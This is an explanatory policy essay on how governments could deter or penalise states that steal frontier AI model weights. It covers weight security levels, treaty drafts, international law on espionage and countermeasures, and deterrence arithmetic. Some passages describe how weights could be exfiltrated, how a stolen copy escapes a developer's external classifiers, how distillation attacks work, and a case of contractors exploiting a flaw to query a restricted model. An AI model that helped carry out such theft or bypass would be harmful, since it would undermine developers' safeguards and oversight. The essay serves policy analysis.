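# Sanctions against states that acquire or use stolen frontier AI models

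## What would be punished, and what sanctions can do

Sanctions are penalties that governments impose on another country, or on people and companies in it, by cutting off money, goods or technology. Governments have used them for decades against weapons programmes, invasions and coups. They could also impose sanctions for stealing an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model, or for using one that somebody else stole.

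Sanctions against states that acquire or use stolen frontier models are meant to fill a gap in proposals for international limits on AI. Suppose a group of states signs an agreement like those in several published drafts, and each member promises to let no company on its territory train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. One country that stays out has no leading AI company and could not afford the training runs that the agreement forbids. Its intelligence service breaks into the network of a member's best laboratory and copies the file that holds the laboratory's strongest model. The country now has a capability that the members wanted to keep scarce, and it has not broken the agreement, because it never signed it. The members cannot take the file back, but they can use sanctions to make the country poorer or the file less useful to it. Whether the threat of sanctions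 would have prevented the theft is a separate question from whether imposing them afterwards would achieve anything, and the answers may differ.

### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

The file in the example contains the model's weights. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's input. In training, the developer starts with random weights, runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model, and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve its output slightly. The final weights contain everything the model has learned.

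Nearly all the expense lies in reaching those values, above all for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Most states could not train such a model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of AI independence for smaller countries, reports that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by between two and three and a half each year, and that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power that developers use to build and run frontier systems.

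Copying a frontier model takes far fewer resources than training one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a hard drive from an ordinary shop. A connection of one gigabit per second would transfer the file in a little over six hours. The thief needs specialised chips to run the model, but a few dozen can hold one copy in memory, whereas a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies at once, takes far more chips than running one copy.

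A thief also escapes some of the developer's safety measures, because developers keep part of them outside the weights. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic, an American company, offers one model under two names. Fable 5 has a broad set of classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has the same weights but fewer blocks. Anthropic lets only invited organisations use Mythos 5, but someone who copied the weights behind Fable 5 would have it too.

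How much a state gains by stealing a model depends on how much better that model is than the ones it can get for free. Moonshot and other Chinese developers give away their models' weights, including those of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests from July 2026 in which the British and American government institutes that test AI compared Kimi K3 with the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. One test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used piece of browser software. The most severe outcome was the ability to run any code the attacker likes, which the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, reached on about twenty vulnerabilities and Kimi K3 reached on none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

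By contrast, the commentary on Anthropic's risk report describes GLM 5.3, another downloadable model, in passing as about as capable as Mythos 5. If downloadable models generally matched frontier ones, there would be little reason to steal weights or to punish the theft. The institutes' measurements deserve more trust than a passing remark, but Woodward and Rogoyski also describe the gap as narrowing. A stolen model therefore loses value as free ones catch up, perhaps within months, while sanctions tend to last for years.

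### Four acts, and some that resemble them

The members in the example have to decide exactly what to punish. They might punish the theft, whether by breaking in, bribing an employee, or walking out of a data centre with a drive. Anthropic (2026) lists this act, the "unauthorized exfiltration" of a model's weights, as a critical safety incident in a policy framework from June.

The state that ends up with the weights may not be the one that stole them. A criminal group could steal and sell them, or one government could pass them to another as a favour. A penalty for theft alone would not reach the recipient, so sanctions would also have to cover buying or receiving stolen weights. That raises the question of whether the recipient knew they were stolen.

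Running the model is a third act and, unlike the first two, it is ongoing. Theft may take an afternoon, but a state that runs a stolen model uses chips and electricity every day to do so, and could stop running it. The state could also let an ally query the model, and the ally would then benefit without ever holding the weights.

Finally, a state can build on the stolen model. It can train the model further on its own data for military or intelligence work, train a new model on its answers, or use it to help develop a successor. The last use may eventually matter most. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in fields that include weapons development and AI itself. The resulting successor might contain none of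 the stolen weights, and deleting the original file would not remove it.

People often confuse stealing weights with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The accusations US agencies made against Chinese companies in 2026 concern distillation. A distiller has no access to the weights. It asks the stronger model many questions, usually through the same service that paying customers use, and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic defines a distillation attack as "unauthorized, systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts" to train a separate model, by getting around controls such as regional restrictions (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). It counts an attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the resulting model improves measurably at coding, hacking or biology.

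A distiller needs a decent model of its own to start from and the computing power to train it, and ends up with an imitation, whereas a thief gets the original. A distiller can also learn only from models it can query, which rules out those a developer keeps for internal use. Anthropic has such a model, called Model 2, which Mowshowitz describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. A thief inside the network could take that too. Developers can make distillation from a released model less effective, as Anthropic tries to do by having a smaller model paraphrase some of the text that Fable 5 produces between steps of a task, but they have no comparable defence once a model's file has been copied. A state with stolen weights can also distil from its own copy as much as it likes, without anyone monitoring its queries.

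Stolen designs or code may save a rival years of research, but the rival still has to pay for the training run, which the non-member in the example cannot do. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recalls that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into the internal messaging system of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and obtained information about its technology. Unauthorised access to a model provides even less. In April 2026 contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. They could put questions to Mythos Preview for about two weeks before Anthropic cut them off, but according to the company they never reached the weights.

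A threat of sanctions that covered all of this as "stolen AI" would probably be weak. Distillation is common and can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use of a commercial service, so a government that promised to punish it as severely as the theft of weights would have to either punish constantly or let most cases go. Governments still have a reason not to ignore distillation, because closing off the easier ways to obtain a frontier model's abilities makes stealing its weights more attractive, as Anthropic expects.

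### How exposed the weights are

RAND, an American research institute, rates the security of model weights on a five-level scale, according to which attackers the defences should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional criminals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop organised cybercrime groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop ordinary operations by hackers working for the most capable states, and level 5 should stop those states' top-priority operations. The scale covers physical theft as well as hacking.

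On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (recounted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has studied the practices of both companies, told the paper that they were "not even fully" at level 3, well below what a defence against China would require. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

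Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The complaint about method is fair, because an outside reviewer can miss defences that a company does not advertise, and the difference between "at" and "just below" level 3 may well depend on such details. But it is a much weaker answer to the main finding, because Anthropic had conceded the same point four months earlier.

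Anthropic protects its strongest models under its own ASL-3 standard (the shared number with RAND's level 3 is a coincidence). When it introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, it described the security measures as protection against non-state attackers, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) keeps to that description. As the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises the relevant appendix, the measures should stop criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic concedes that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar of protecting against those attackers. RAND's level 3 does cover insiders, which may be one reason a reviewer would hesitate to award it.

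The appendix lists ten protective measures. For instance, two people must approve any access to the weights, and staff must use hardware keys to log in. Another measure limits how fast data can leave the network. At an illustrative limit of ten megabits per second, a 2.8-terabyte file would take about 26 days to leave instead of six hours, so somebody might notice the transfer. The limit would not stop a person from carrying the file out on a drive. Anthropic has blacked out its caveats on six of the ten measures in the public version.

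Anthropic expects model theft to become harder to prevent, for reasons that would also apply to its competitors. Developers keep adding data centres, run by different providers with uneven security. As models improve, attackers get better tools faster than defences mature. The incentive to steal models also grows as developers check customers' identities more strictly and make distillation less rewarding.

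To close the gap, the companies would need to cut systems off from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and give employees less access, among other measures, according to Rosen, as reported by Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. All of these could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks that the laboratories could do a lot more and that the government should require it. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies have started to recruit from US intelligence agencies.

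Anthropic's roadmap gives an idea of how quickly security can improve. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, though without matching physical security, and planned to run some models in isolation in the near future. It aims to complete a broad hardening of its systems by July 2027, some months after it thinks AI might begin to automate research. Until at least then, anyone who wants to keep frontier weights away from a determined state has to rely partly on something other than security measures.

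As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that any state holds stolen frontier weights. The *Financial Times* reported exposure, not a theft. But the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that no state has them, because a state with a copy would have good reason to hide it, and a developer that cannot reliably keep such attackers out may not always learn of a breach.

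### Financial, trade and technology sanctions

The most severe financial sanctions are blocking sanctions, which freeze a target's assets and forbid dealings with it. In February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine by freezing around $300 billion in reserves that Russia's central bank held with them.

Trade sanctions stop goods from entering or leaving a country. The United Nations Security Council banned North Korea's coal exports in August 2017 to reduce the income available for its nuclear and missile programmes.

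Technology sanctions withhold particular equipment, software or know-how. The United States often imposes them through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties. Exporters need a licence to supply anyone on the list, and licences are usually refused. The department added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019, and Huawei lost access to many American chips and programs.

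Governments can also apply this last kind of control to AI models themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. The order was a general export control rather than a sanction on one offender. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Such an order would not cut off a state with stolen weights, which could run the model on its own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski use the episode to argue for guarantees of access and for capabilities that countries control themselves. A less scrupulous government could conclude that it should steal a copy while it can.

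Sanctions also differ in whom they bind. Primary sanctions bind the people and companies of the country that imposes them, along with transactions that pass through its territory or its banks. Under American primary sanctions, a Turkish or Chinese firm may still trade with the target if it avoids any connection to the United States. Secondary sanctions penalize such third parties for dealing with the target. In 2012 the US Treasury cut the Chinese Bank of Kunlun off from the American financial system for doing business with sanctioned Iranian banks. Secondary sanctions work by forcing a choice, in this case between Iranian customers and access to dollars. They matter a great deal for stolen models, because a non-member that needs chips, cloud computing or engineers will look for them wherever the members' own laws do not reach.

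### Deterrence, compellence and denial

A government can impose any of these measures with three different aims. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a cost that outweighs its benefit. In the simplest version, a state that weighs gains and losses evenly will refrain if

p × C > B,

where B is what it expects to gain from the stolen model, C is the cost of the sanctions to it, and p is the probability, as the state itself sees it, that others will discover the theft, trace it and carry out the threat. If p is 30 per cent, the sanctions have to hurt more than three times as much as the model helps. C also counts only the cost that the theft would add. Penalties that the state already bears, and would go on bearing if it behaved, drop out of the sum.

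Compellence, a word that the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, means using pressure to make a state stop or undo something it is already doing. It requires a demand that the state can meet, a way for others to see that it has done so, and a believable promise to lift the pressure afterwards. "Delete the weights" is a poor demand because a state can erase the file in front of inspectors and secretly keep another copy. Members would do better to demand things they can check, such as the closure of a data centre, regular inspections or accession to the agreement.

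Denial means withholding what a state needs to carry out an act or profit from it. It works to the extent that the state lacks what is withheld and cannot get it elsewhere, and it does not depend on changing anybody's mind.

The same measure can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For example, the threat of a freeze on central bank reserves, announced in advance, could deter a country that keeps large sums abroad. Once the theft has happened, a freeze is almost useless for denial because it does not slow the servers running the model. It might still compel the country to meet a demand, if the states imposing it have agreed on one they can verify and are ready to release the money in return.

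An embargo on AI chips has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can limit how many copies of a stolen model a country runs and how much further training it does, even if the country's leaders don't believe the members' threats. But it deters theft only if the country expects to keep receiving chips as long as it does not steal. These aims conflict, because denial works best when it starts before the country has built up a stock of chips and continues regardless of its conduct, while deterrence requires the members to hold the penalty back until the country misbehaves. A government that has already cut a country off from chips as a precaution will need a different threat to deter it from stealing a model to run on the chips it has.

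## How members of an AI agreement could lawfully penalise a state outside it

Under one of the most detailed drafts of an AI treaty, members would refuse chips to non-members from the start, as a precaution, and keep sanctions in reserve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out this draft article by article, with a commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would govern through an Executive Council, on which each would have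 a veto, and a technical body would handle permits and inspections.

### The MIRI draft, clause by clause

Article I reserves the most important chips for members because only members accept supervision. It also requires each member to assist, or at least not impede, other members' reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-member states. A member could comply with that clause by doing nothing, but helping a non-member evade an embargo would presumably breach it.

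Article VI implements the chip rule by requiring members to get the technical body's authorisation before selling AI chips or the equipment for making them. Sales to non-members face a "presumption of denial", which is slightly short of a ban because the body could still approve a sale. Members would also need authorisation to sell non-members any other chip of the 28-nanometre generation or later, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. The draft leaves non-members' access to rented chips and AI services open, but according to the commentary, members could cut off both. None of these restrictions depends on how the non-member behaves, so a peaceful country that declined to sign would face the same presumption as one that stole a model.

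Sanctions first appear in Article XI, which deals with disputes among members. If the Council finds that a member has violated the agreement, it may demand extra monitoring, require the member to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the "Protective Actions" of Article XII. The procedure covers only complaints against members, so the Council could not use it against a non-member.

Article XII allows members to take Protective Actions against any state, "whether a Party or a non-Party", on credible evidence that it is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, members should first try other steps, listed as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The list does not oblige members to take any of these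 steps or specify how long they should last. A member that takes a Protective Action must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, but a member that imposes the earlier sanctions need not, which is a serious gap if those sanctions are meant to compel a state to change its behaviour.

Article XV lets a member leave if it gives twelve months' notice and first surrenders or disables its large chip clusters. Article XII still applies to that state after it leaves. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea as precedent, but concede that those sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

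No article of the agreement mentions stolen weights. The closest provisions guard against leaks through the agreement's inspections. Inspectors may not take storage devices away from a training site, and when the technical body tests a model, members cannot access it without the owner's permission. These provisions do not address theft by a non-member's intelligence service, which would take place outside the inspections.

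The draft's limits also would not cover much of what such a state does with a stolen model, because they apply mainly to training. Running a finished model (inference) would trigger Article XII only if the state was aiming for superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A stolen model that writes software or breaks into networks does not meet that definition. Running it on a large unmonitored cluster would break the draft's rules for members, but even then Article XII would apply to an outside state only if it was aiming for superintelligence.

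Building on the stolen model is more likely to count, because the draft presumes that unauthorised development beyond its training limits aims at superintelligence. The limits are 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for a new model and 10²³ for further training of an existing one. On the draft's assumptions, sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would reach the lower limit in roughly ten weeks. A state could therefore adapt the model lightly without exceeding the limit, but an ambitious programme of further training would exceed it. The draft also prohibits research into better training methods, whether people or a stolen model carry it out.

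The draft treaty focuses on training because Scher and colleagues want governments to stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. Once such a model exists, they write, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive measures. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously that dangerous. If Anthropic is right that AI may automate much of AI research as soon as early 2027, a treaty signed after that date would need a clause on possession and use, which the draft lacks.

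### Other proposals

Other designs have the same gap, for different reasons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, which appeared online in July 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members would refuse large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safety and security standards, and would reconsider if the state came into compliance. Only a few countries would have to take part, because the companies that dominate chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. However, the penalty is for failing to regulate one's own developers, and a state that steals a model may have none.

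*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using access to markets instead. An international organisation would certify countries whose AI regulation met minimum standards, and certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified ones. They could also withhold chips from uncertified countries. Each certified country would enforce these restrictions through its own laws, so it could act without allies. It might have to enforce them to keep its certificate, in which case it would need allies to avoid doing so. The model is aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls below international standards.

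Trager and colleagues mention theft as a concern, but their scheme covers only civilian AI. It excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for its military or intelligence services, the most likely users of stolen weights. In one place they describe the import rule as requiring any AI used to develop a product to have been trained in a certified country. A model stolen from a Californian laboratory would meet that requirement. Negotiators could easily fix the wording, but it shows that the scheme was not designed to deal with theft.

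Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement among China and the NATO countries. Some states outside it have a much smaller, but not negligible, capacity to build frontier AI, and Finke expects the signatories to press them to join. If a non-signatory starts to catch up, a signatory may withdraw on four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builder has taken to finish a frontier data centre. But a non-signatory with stolen weights needs no training run, so it could draw close to the signatories' best models long before the notice period ended. Members might then leave the agreement, so they have a reason to want a penalty they could impose while remaining in it.

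### Penalties that need no justification

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty binds only states that consent to it, and under Article 35 it can place an obligation on an outsider only if the outsider expressly accepts that obligation in writing. A non-member acting "in violation of" the MIRI draft's articles, as the draft puts it, would therefore not by that fact be breaking international law. The phrase matters among the members, who promise not to retaliate against one another for Protective Actions. A treaty rule can also come to bind all states as custom, but that requires a general practice that states accept as law, and no such practice exists for limits on AI training.

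Members can penalise a state in many ways even if it has broken no rule. Such acts of retorsion are unfriendly but lawful, and include expelling diplomats, refusing visas, ending aid and declining to sell something. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary ban on intervention in another state's affairs, since a state may stop trading with another unless a treaty or some other specific obligation prevents it. But the Court found that the embargo breached a treaty of friendship and commerce that the two countries had signed in 1956.

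Retorsion also lets a government punish spying without having to show that spying is illegal. In April 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and sanctioned several Russian technology companies, partly in response to the SolarWinds operation. In that operation, Russian intelligence had entered American government networks through a tampered software update.

### Countermeasures, and whether spying is a wrong

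Members need a stronger justification when a sanction would breach a duty they owe the target. They can sometimes justify it as a countermeasure, an act that would normally be unlawful but that the law excuses because it responds to an earlier wrong by the target. The usual source for the rules is the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts accept much of their content as customary international law. Article 22 excuses countermeasures, and Articles 49 to 54 limit their use.

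A state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong, and only to make that state stop and repair the damage, not to punish it. The measures must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and they must not involve force or violate basic human rights. Before acting, the injured state must normally demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. It must end the measures once the responsible state complies.

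The law of countermeasures allows states to compel a thief to meet its obligations, but not to punish it to deter others. With stolen weights, there may be no ongoing breach to stop, because the copying ends when the file arrives and the law may treat keeping the file as only a lasting effect of the theft. The thief's duty to repair the damage is a more useful basis for countermeasures because it includes restoring the earlier situation where possible, which would mean deleting every copy. But outsiders can hardly verify deletion, so they would not know when the law required them to lift the countermeasures.

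All this assumes that the theft broke international law, which is unsettled. No general treaty forbids spying in peacetime, and nearly every capable government does it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by international lawyers convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, concluded that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, though the method used may. The ban on intervention probably does not help, because it covers only coercion, and copying a file is not coercive. A better argument rests on sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. France said in 2019 that a state's cyberattack on French computer systems can violate French sovereignty, but the British attorney general had argued in 2018 that current international law contains no separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations.

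Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that an agent who enters another country to spy on its computers violates that country's sovereignty, but they disagreed about whether spying from abroad does so if it causes no damage. A state may therefore be in a worse legal position if its officer carries a model's weights out of a foreign data centre on a drive than if he copies the same file over the internet from home.

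In 2015 the G20 leaders agreed that no country should conduct or support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. This is a political promise, not a legally binding one, and it does not cover theft for military use. A state that only bought or received the weights has an even stronger defence, because international law has no general offence of handling stolen goods. It might share responsibility if it knowingly helped with the theft, but only if the theft itself broke international law.

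If the theft breached international law, the injured state is the one that hosts the laboratory, and lawyers disagree about whether other members may also take countermeasures. Article 54 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility preserves the right of other states to take "lawful measures" over breaches that harm a collective interest, but it does not settle whether these include countermeasures. States have sometimes acted as if they do. The European Community, for example, banned Argentine imports in 1982 after the invasion of the Falkland Islands, though it could also appeal to a security exception in trade law. In 2019, Estonia's president argued that uninjured states may take countermeasures in support of a victim of a cyber operation, and France rejected the idea the same year. The main precedents concern invasion, apartheid and atrocities, so a stolen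 model is a weaker case unless states come to regard the spread of dangerous AI as an injury to all of them.

### What follows for each kind of sanction

Whether espionage breaks international law hardly matters for visa bans and refusals to export, because these are retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts) unless a treaty forbids them. A government can usually also freeze assets on its territory that belong to companies and officials involved in a theft, though an investment treaty may give the target state's companies some protection.

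The legality of freezing a central bank's reserves is more doubtful. Some lawyers believe that state immunity protects the reserves from a freeze. Others answer that immunity restrains courts and does not cover a freeze ordered by a government. If the first group is right, members could justify a freeze only as a countermeasure. They would then have to show that the state had clearly broken international law, and that members it had not injured were still entitled to respond. The freeze of Russia's reserves is an imperfect precedent, because the invasion of Ukraine was about as clear a breach of international law as a state can commit. Confiscating the money would be harder to defend than freezing it, because a countermeasure should be reversible.

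Secondary sanctions can penalise a foreign bank for handling the thief's payments, even though neither the bank nor its government stole anything. Countermeasures excuse only the breach of duties owed to the wrongdoer, so if a penalty on a Chinese bank violated a duty to China, a theft by some other country would not excuse it. The United States has a fairly strong legal case for closing its own financial system to the bank, which looks like retorsion, but a weaker one for fining a foreign company over dealings with no American connection. Since 1996, a European Union law has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions of this sort.

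### The security exception in trade law

The treaty that a trade sanction is most likely to breach is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). In general, WTO members must treat one another's goods equally and may not prohibit imports or exports. Article XXI makes an exception for action that a member "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, in specified circumstances that include war and any "other emergency in international relations". Members of an AI agreement could embargo North Korea and Iran without needing this exception, because neither is in the WTO, but most other states that might steal a model are WTO members.

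Governments long disagreed about whether anyone could review a claim under Article XXI. In 2016 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that Article XXI left the whole matter to its own judgement. In April 2019 the panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* ruled that it could review Russia's claim, and upheld the claim on the facts. It held that the existence of an emergency is an objective question that a panel can answer. Armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis may qualify, but ordinary political and economic quarrels do not. Once an emergency exists, the government largely decides for itself what its security requires, provided that it acts in good faith and the measure is plausibly connected to the interest the government names.

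A member could probably meet this standard if the theft of a model that can attack networks or help design weapons caused a real crisis between the two states. A chip embargo would be obviously connected to the danger, but the member would need to explain how a ban on the thief's textiles is connected, perhaps by arguing that the revenue pays for running the model. The exception would be much harder to use for a standing import ban like the one Trager and colleagues propose, which would apply to uncertified countries even in calm times and without any theft. Defenders of such a ban would probably have to rely on other exceptions, such as the one for protecting human life and health.

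Losing a World Trade Organization (WTO) case carries a modest practical risk. In 2022 WTO panels rejected American security defences in disputes over steel and aluminium tariffs and over the labelling of goods from Hong Kong. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so the rulings did not take effect.

### The Security Council

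A resolution of the UN Security Council would remove most of these problems. If the Council determines that a situation threatens international peace, it can order sanctions under Article 41 of the UN Charter. Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry them out, including the target and other states outside the AI agreement. Under Article 103, this obligation prevails over conflicting treaties, and the WTO agreement has an exception for action under the Charter. Nobody would have to decide whether espionage is unlawful, because a threat to peace need not involve a breach of law.

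The UN Security Council could also act before any theft occurred. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all states to adopt laws to keep non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A similar resolution could forbid states to acquire or keep stolen frontier weights. It would bind states outside the agreement, which the members' own treaty cannot do.

The obstacle to a Security Council resolution is political, since passing one requires nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. The agreement Finke imagines would include all of those five except Russia, and the MIRI draft starts with two of them. Any of the five could still use its veto to protect itself or a friendly state. Trager and colleagues call referral to the Council "highly politicized" and think AI requires faster responses.

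### Whether it is fair to punish outsiders

A non-member could object that other governments wrote these limits without its consent and now want to punish it for ignoring them. Belfield acknowledges that critics would accuse a chips agreement, as they do the NPT, of unfairly dividing the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. This criticism is stronger against the MIRI draft, and joining would not resolve it, because the two founding members can amend the agreement between themselves, while any other member may only make recommendations unless the founders admit it to the Council.

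The best argument for penalising a state outside the agreement is that theft injures its victim whatever treaties exist. The laboratory loses exclusive control of a model that was very expensive to develop, and its government no longer knows who holds a dangerous tool. Even a state that has not accepted limits on training can understand that others will respond if it breaks into their computers.

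This reply justifies less than the members may want. It covers theft and knowingly buying stolen weights, but not withholding chips from a country that has taken nothing, which needs a separate argument based on safety. The reply also ties the size of the penalty to the victim's injury, while members who mainly want to keep a capability scarce may prefer a far harsher one. And it sounds unconvincing from governments that defend their own right to spy. They could answer that objection by promising not to steal one another's models and accepting the same penalties if they did. The MIRI draft covers inspections in detail but contains no such general promise, even between the United States and China.

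## The case that threatened sanctions deter theft

Members of an AI agreement could fill the gap in these drafts with a standing threat that any state which steals a frontier model, or knowingly takes a stolen one, will lose access to their markets and banks. Supporters hope this would deter a country that sells most of its exports to the members, borrows in their currencies and keeps its reserves with them.

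### What the threat has to outweigh

The threat deters if its expected cost to the state exceeds the gain from the model, or

V < q × L,

where V is the model's value to the state, L the loss from new penalties, and q the chance that they follow, which is the product of the chances of detection, attribution and imposition.

A hypothetical country values the use of a stolen model at $2 billion. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the theft is detected, a 70 per cent chance that the members then trace it to the country, and a 50 per cent chance that they then act. The overall chance of sanctions is q = 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, so the loss from sanctions, L, must exceed $2 billion ÷ 0.21, or about $9.5 billion, to deter the theft. If the country depends on trade and a break with the members would cost it $40 billion, its expected loss is $8.4 billion, more than four times what the model is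 worth to it.

With losses this large, the threat can deter theft even if the members aren't very reliable. A possible loss of $40 billion outweighs a gain of $2 billion as long as q is above 5 per cent. If the chances of detection and attribution stay the same, the government will be deterred if it believes there is more than about a 12 per cent chance that the members will carry out their threat. Even a government that expects to hide the theft well, and puts the chance of detection at 20 per cent instead of 60, would be deterred by a possible loss of more than about $29 billion, which is below the $40 billion it faces.

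By the same arithmetic, a threat will not deter a state that would lose less from new penalties than it would gain from theft. If a state hardly trades with the members, or already bears most of the sanctions they could impose, new penalties might cost it only $1 billion. Even certain punishment would then not outweigh a gain of $2 billion.

Nobody has a good estimate of V for a real state, and a government that thought the model would decide a war might value it above any conceivable loss of trade. The formula also treats a state as a single actor. In practice, the intelligence service would benefit from the model while exporters bore the losses, and a ruler who depends more on the intelligence service than on exporters may count only part of L.

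### Sanctions imposed and sanctions only threatened

People who doubt that sanctions deter anyone usually point out that sanctions seldom seem to work. The best-known count is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. In the second edition (1990), they judged 40 of 115 cases since 1914 successful, or about 34 per cent. They called a case a success if the states imposing the sanctions got at least part of what they wanted and the sanctions contributed substantially to that.

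In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. He concluded that force had directly or indirectly decided eighteen of the others, and he found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concession. Six did not meet his definition of economic sanctions, and he judged the last three impossible to determine. Elliott disputed the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

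Much of this disagreement is about how much credit sanctions deserve when force also plays a part. The looser standard may be reasonable for an agreement like the MIRI draft, which keeps military strikes in reserve, because its members would mainly care whether the whole package worked. Pape's count matters more to anyone who hopes that sanctions will replace force. Pape says states hold out because nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they see as the country's interests, competent governments find substitutes for the missing goods, and unpopular governments shift the hardship onto groups without power.

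*Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, a 2014 essay by Hufbauer, still finds success in about a third of 224 episodes, but the rate varies a great deal with the target. Sanctions worked in 46 per cent of cases where the two sides had been on cordial terms, but in only 18 per cent where they had been antagonists. They worked against 47 per cent of democracies and 27 per cent of autocracies. When the aim was ambitious, such as weakening a country's military or stopping it from using force abroad, they succeeded in 15 of 53 episodes since 1970. Making a state give up a frontier model would probably count as an ambitious aim.

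These figures don't measure deterrence, because they come almost entirely from imposed sanctions. Drezner (2003) reports in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that only five of the cases in the Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott data ended at the threat stage. He argues that the data therefore miss most of the successes. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would rather concede than suffer them has good reason to concede before they start. Targets that let sanctions begin tend to be those that care most about the issue or thought the threat was a bluff.

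Drezner tested this on 195 cases in which the United States had pressed other countries over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. American law sets out a formal procedure for threatening sanctions in these disputes, so the threats leave a public record. The United States never imposed sanctions in 69 per cent of the cases. Two-thirds of those cases brought significant concessions, compared with 42 per cent of the cases in which it did impose sanctions. The gap appeared in all three groups and was widest for labour standards, where threats alone worked in 15 of 26 cases and imposed sanctions worked in none of seven.

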